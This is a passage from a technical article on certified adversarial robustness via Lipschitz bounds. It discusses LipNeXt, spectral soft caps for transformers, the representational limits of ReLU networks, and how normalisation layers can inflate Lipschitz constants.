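LipNeXt instead keeps its weight matrices orthogonal by multiplying each one, at every training step, by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix A. This exponential is always orthogonal. For the smallest steps, the algorithm replaces it with I + A + A²/2. Multiplying this approximation by its transpose gives I + A⁴/4, so a step with ‖A‖ below 0.05 stretches any vector by less than one part in a million. The errors could still accumulate over many thousands of steps, so the algorithm resets all singular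 values to exactly 1 after every pass through the training data.

LipNeXt also has no ordinary convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. They therefore shift some channels by one position in each direction and use orthogonal matrices to combine the channels.

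### Enforcing a bound throughout training

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) returned to limiting only the largest singular values, aiming to extend such limits to transformers. Much of their method depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The spectral norm of an update has no fixed limit under the common optimiser AdamW, but is at most the learning rate η under a newer one, Muon.

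That limit turns even ordinary weight decay into a strict cap. Each step shrinks a matrix by the factor 1 − λη and then adds an update of norm at most η. A matrix of norm w can grow no further once

w·(1 − λη) + η = w

which gives w = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the norm can't grow beyond 10.

Weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same proportion. Newhouse and colleagues designed an alternative, the "spectral soft cap", that acts mainly on large ones. It applies two polynomials in turn to every singular value:

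σ ← σ − α·σ³, then σ ← σ + α·σ³

With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.2 falls by only about 0.005 per cent. The Parseval update pushes small singular values up towards 1. The algorithm calculates the smallest α that offsets the largest growth an update could cause at the cap, so the norm never exceeds the cap, but no such proof exists for AdamW.

The robustness test compared two small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. One used Muon and the soft cap with a limit of 3 per matrix, and had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The other used AdamW and weight decay, and had a bound of 7,618.8. Both had about 45 per cent clean accuracy. On 2,000 test images, the constrained network's accuracy fell more gradually as the ℓ2 budget grew, and was higher than the other network's at larger budgets.

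Those bounds are stated in terms of vectors' root mean square instead of their Euclidean length. The network has 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, so multiplying by √(10/3072) converts them to Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435. If the inputs are on the usual scale from 0 to 1, a certificate at 36/255 would then require a margin of 0.17 in the constrained network and 87 in the other.

The difference in robustness is probably much smaller than the five-hundredfold difference between the bounds, because smaller weights alone can lower a bound, as in the two-matrix example. The constrained network also gave the correct class a lower average probability on clean images, which suggests smaller margins. The experiment compared only one pair of networks, which differed in optimiser as well as constraint, and measured their accuracy under an unnamed attack. It supports a link between lower bounds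 and robustness, but gives no certified accuracy. An accuracy of 45 per cent is far below the 75 per cent of the convolutional network with Cayley layers.

### Transformers as the bound tightens

A standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant to limit. Its attention layers compare parts of the input by multiplying their vectors together, so sensitivity grows with the size of the input. Newhouse and colleagues made four changes:

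- They scaled the products in attention by 1/d instead of 1/√d, where d is the length of the vectors. Attention then has a constant of 1 for inputs of unit size.
- They replaced each skip connection with a weighted average that gives the new block a weight of 1/N, where N is the number of such connections.
- They divided the activation function GELU by its steepest slope, 1.1289.
- They removed the normalisation layers.

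A transformer with two million parameters, trained to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, reached 60 per cent accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was lower than that of a larger published baseline, but Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

The bound became a severe restriction for a model with 145 million parameters that predicted the next token, a word or part of a word, in internet text. The cap is the largest norm allowed for any weight matrix, in the root-mean-square measure.

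| Cap and method | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy, per cent | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, standard design | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| 16, spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 | 160 |
| 8, spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2 | 103 |
| 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 | 292 |
| 1, spectral normalisation | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 | 14 |

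The Lipschitz-bounded model needed four times as much training text to match the standard design's accuracy, and its bound was then 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to certify any useful robustness. Lowering the bound to 10 nearly halved the accuracy.

The bound grows so large because the weighted averages keep it small only when each block has a constant near 1. Two matrices with norms of 8 can give a block a constant of 64. With N = 24, such a block multiplies the bound by 23/24 + 64/24, or about 3.6, and 24 of them multiply it by more than 10¹³. Attention increases the bound far more, since its constant depends on the size of its inputs, which the algorithm must also bound in the worst case.

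The actual network probably stays far from that worst case. Its largest activation over 393,000 tokens was 160, about a thousandth of the standard design's maximum. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the bound is loose, but small activations on ordinary text don't limit what an attacker could achieve. With spectral normalisation, they used two rounds of power iteration, and the weight norms exceeded the cap by around 10 per cent in practice, so a strict certificate would have to use the true norms.

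### What norm-limited ReLU networks cannot represent

Part of the lost accuracy may come from the activation function. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, considered the absolute value |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The first layer has weights 1 and −1, and the second adds the two results. In the ℓ∞ norm, the layers have Lipschitz constants of 1 and 2, so the layerwise bound is 2.

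No ReLU network can compute |x| with a layerwise Lipschitz bound below 2. The proof adds up all the changes in a network's slope along any line through the input space, plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends. A linear function of slope w has a total of 2|w|. ReLU never increases this total, and a weighted sum of functions has at most the weighted sum of their totals, so a network with a layerwise bound of k has a total of at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and the ends contribute 1 each, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine turns has a total of 20, so it needs a bound of at least 10, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The certified radius is then at least ten times smaller than the true constant would allow.

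This proof covers the ℓ∞ norm. Huster and colleagues extend it to Euclidean norms by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. This is false, because a column with entries 1 and 1 has a spectral norm of √2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. The result about |x| still holds for Euclidean norms, however. Suppose every matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the output has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at the kink. Then no layer can shrink the effect of a change in x. ReLU shrinks it whenever it switches off a unit that responds to x, so all such units must stay on for every x. The network is then linear and can't compute |x|.

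Activation functions that keep the whole signal remove this obstacle. Trockman and Kolter used MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs, and found it more effective than ReLU. MaxMin belongs to the GroupSort family, which Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed in 2019. To compute |x| with MaxMin, the first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). MaxMin sorts this pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a second layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 returns |x|. Both layers have a spectral norm of 1. With ReLU in place of MaxMin and the best signs in the second layer, weights of the same size yield only |x|/2. In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues use an activation based on the absolute value.

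Huster and colleagues found that 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 away in Euclidean distance from the nearest image of another class. A function therefore exists that classifies all these images correctly with a certified radius of 2.29, sixteen times the usual 36/255, so they did not conclude that small Lipschitz constants are incompatible with accurate classification. The function memorises the images and would do badly on new ones, so the result doesn't show that training can find a useful classifier with such certificates. Their certified networks fell well short even on the training images, which suggested that the networks were too restricted. LipNeXt improved steadily with size, which is consistent with that explanation.

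### Normalisation layers

Tsuzuku and colleagues had shown that batch normalisation can undo a limit on the weights. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that the damage can grow exponentially with depth. For every depth m, they show that there are orthogonal weight matrices for which the network's Lipschitz constant is at least

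C · e^(γm)

where C and γ are positive and do not depend on m. The network has no activation functions, and orthogonal matrices preserve length, so normalisation alone causes the growth. They extend the result to ReLU networks.

The input in this theorem is a whole batch, and each normalisation layer uses the statistics of that batch. A batch of two images illustrates the mechanism. If the images are identical, their features stay identical through every layer. If they differ very slightly, normalisation can enlarge the difference from layer to layer, because it divides a feature with little variation by a small number. If the difference grew by 50 per cent per layer, it would be about 3,300 times as large after 20 layers. The batch of identical images and the batch of slightly different ones would then have very different outputs, even though the two batches were almost the same at the start.

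The large amplification this bound allows can actually occur. Soleymani and colleagues show that a linear classifier on top of such a network can have a substantial margin on a clean input and still change its prediction after an exponentially small perturbation. But their example uses specially constructed weights and inputs. When they measured random pairs of nearby inputs in the same kind of network, the amplification hardly grew with depth.

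In tests of trained networks with random noise, a ResNet-56 with batch normalisation lost much more accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the noise added new patterns to an image than when equally strong noise only changed the strength of existing patterns. The theory predicts this difference, but comparing kinds of noise within one network doesn't establish that normalisation caused it. Random noise is also a poor substitute for an adversarial attack.

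At inference, batch normalisation uses stored statistics, so one image can't affect another's output. The exponential theorem doesn't directly cover this case, but each channel's fixed multiplier can still be large. A channel with a stored variance of 0.01 and a learned scale factor of 1 has a multiplier of about 10. A valid certificate has to account for these multipliers, as Lipschitz-margin training does.

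The simplest remedy is to leave normalisation out, but something else must then keep training stable. Trockman and Kolter rely on orthogonal layers for this. Newhouse and colleagues found that capping the weight norms was enough for transformers. When they removed both the normalisation layers and the caps from the 145-million-parameter model, training diverged.
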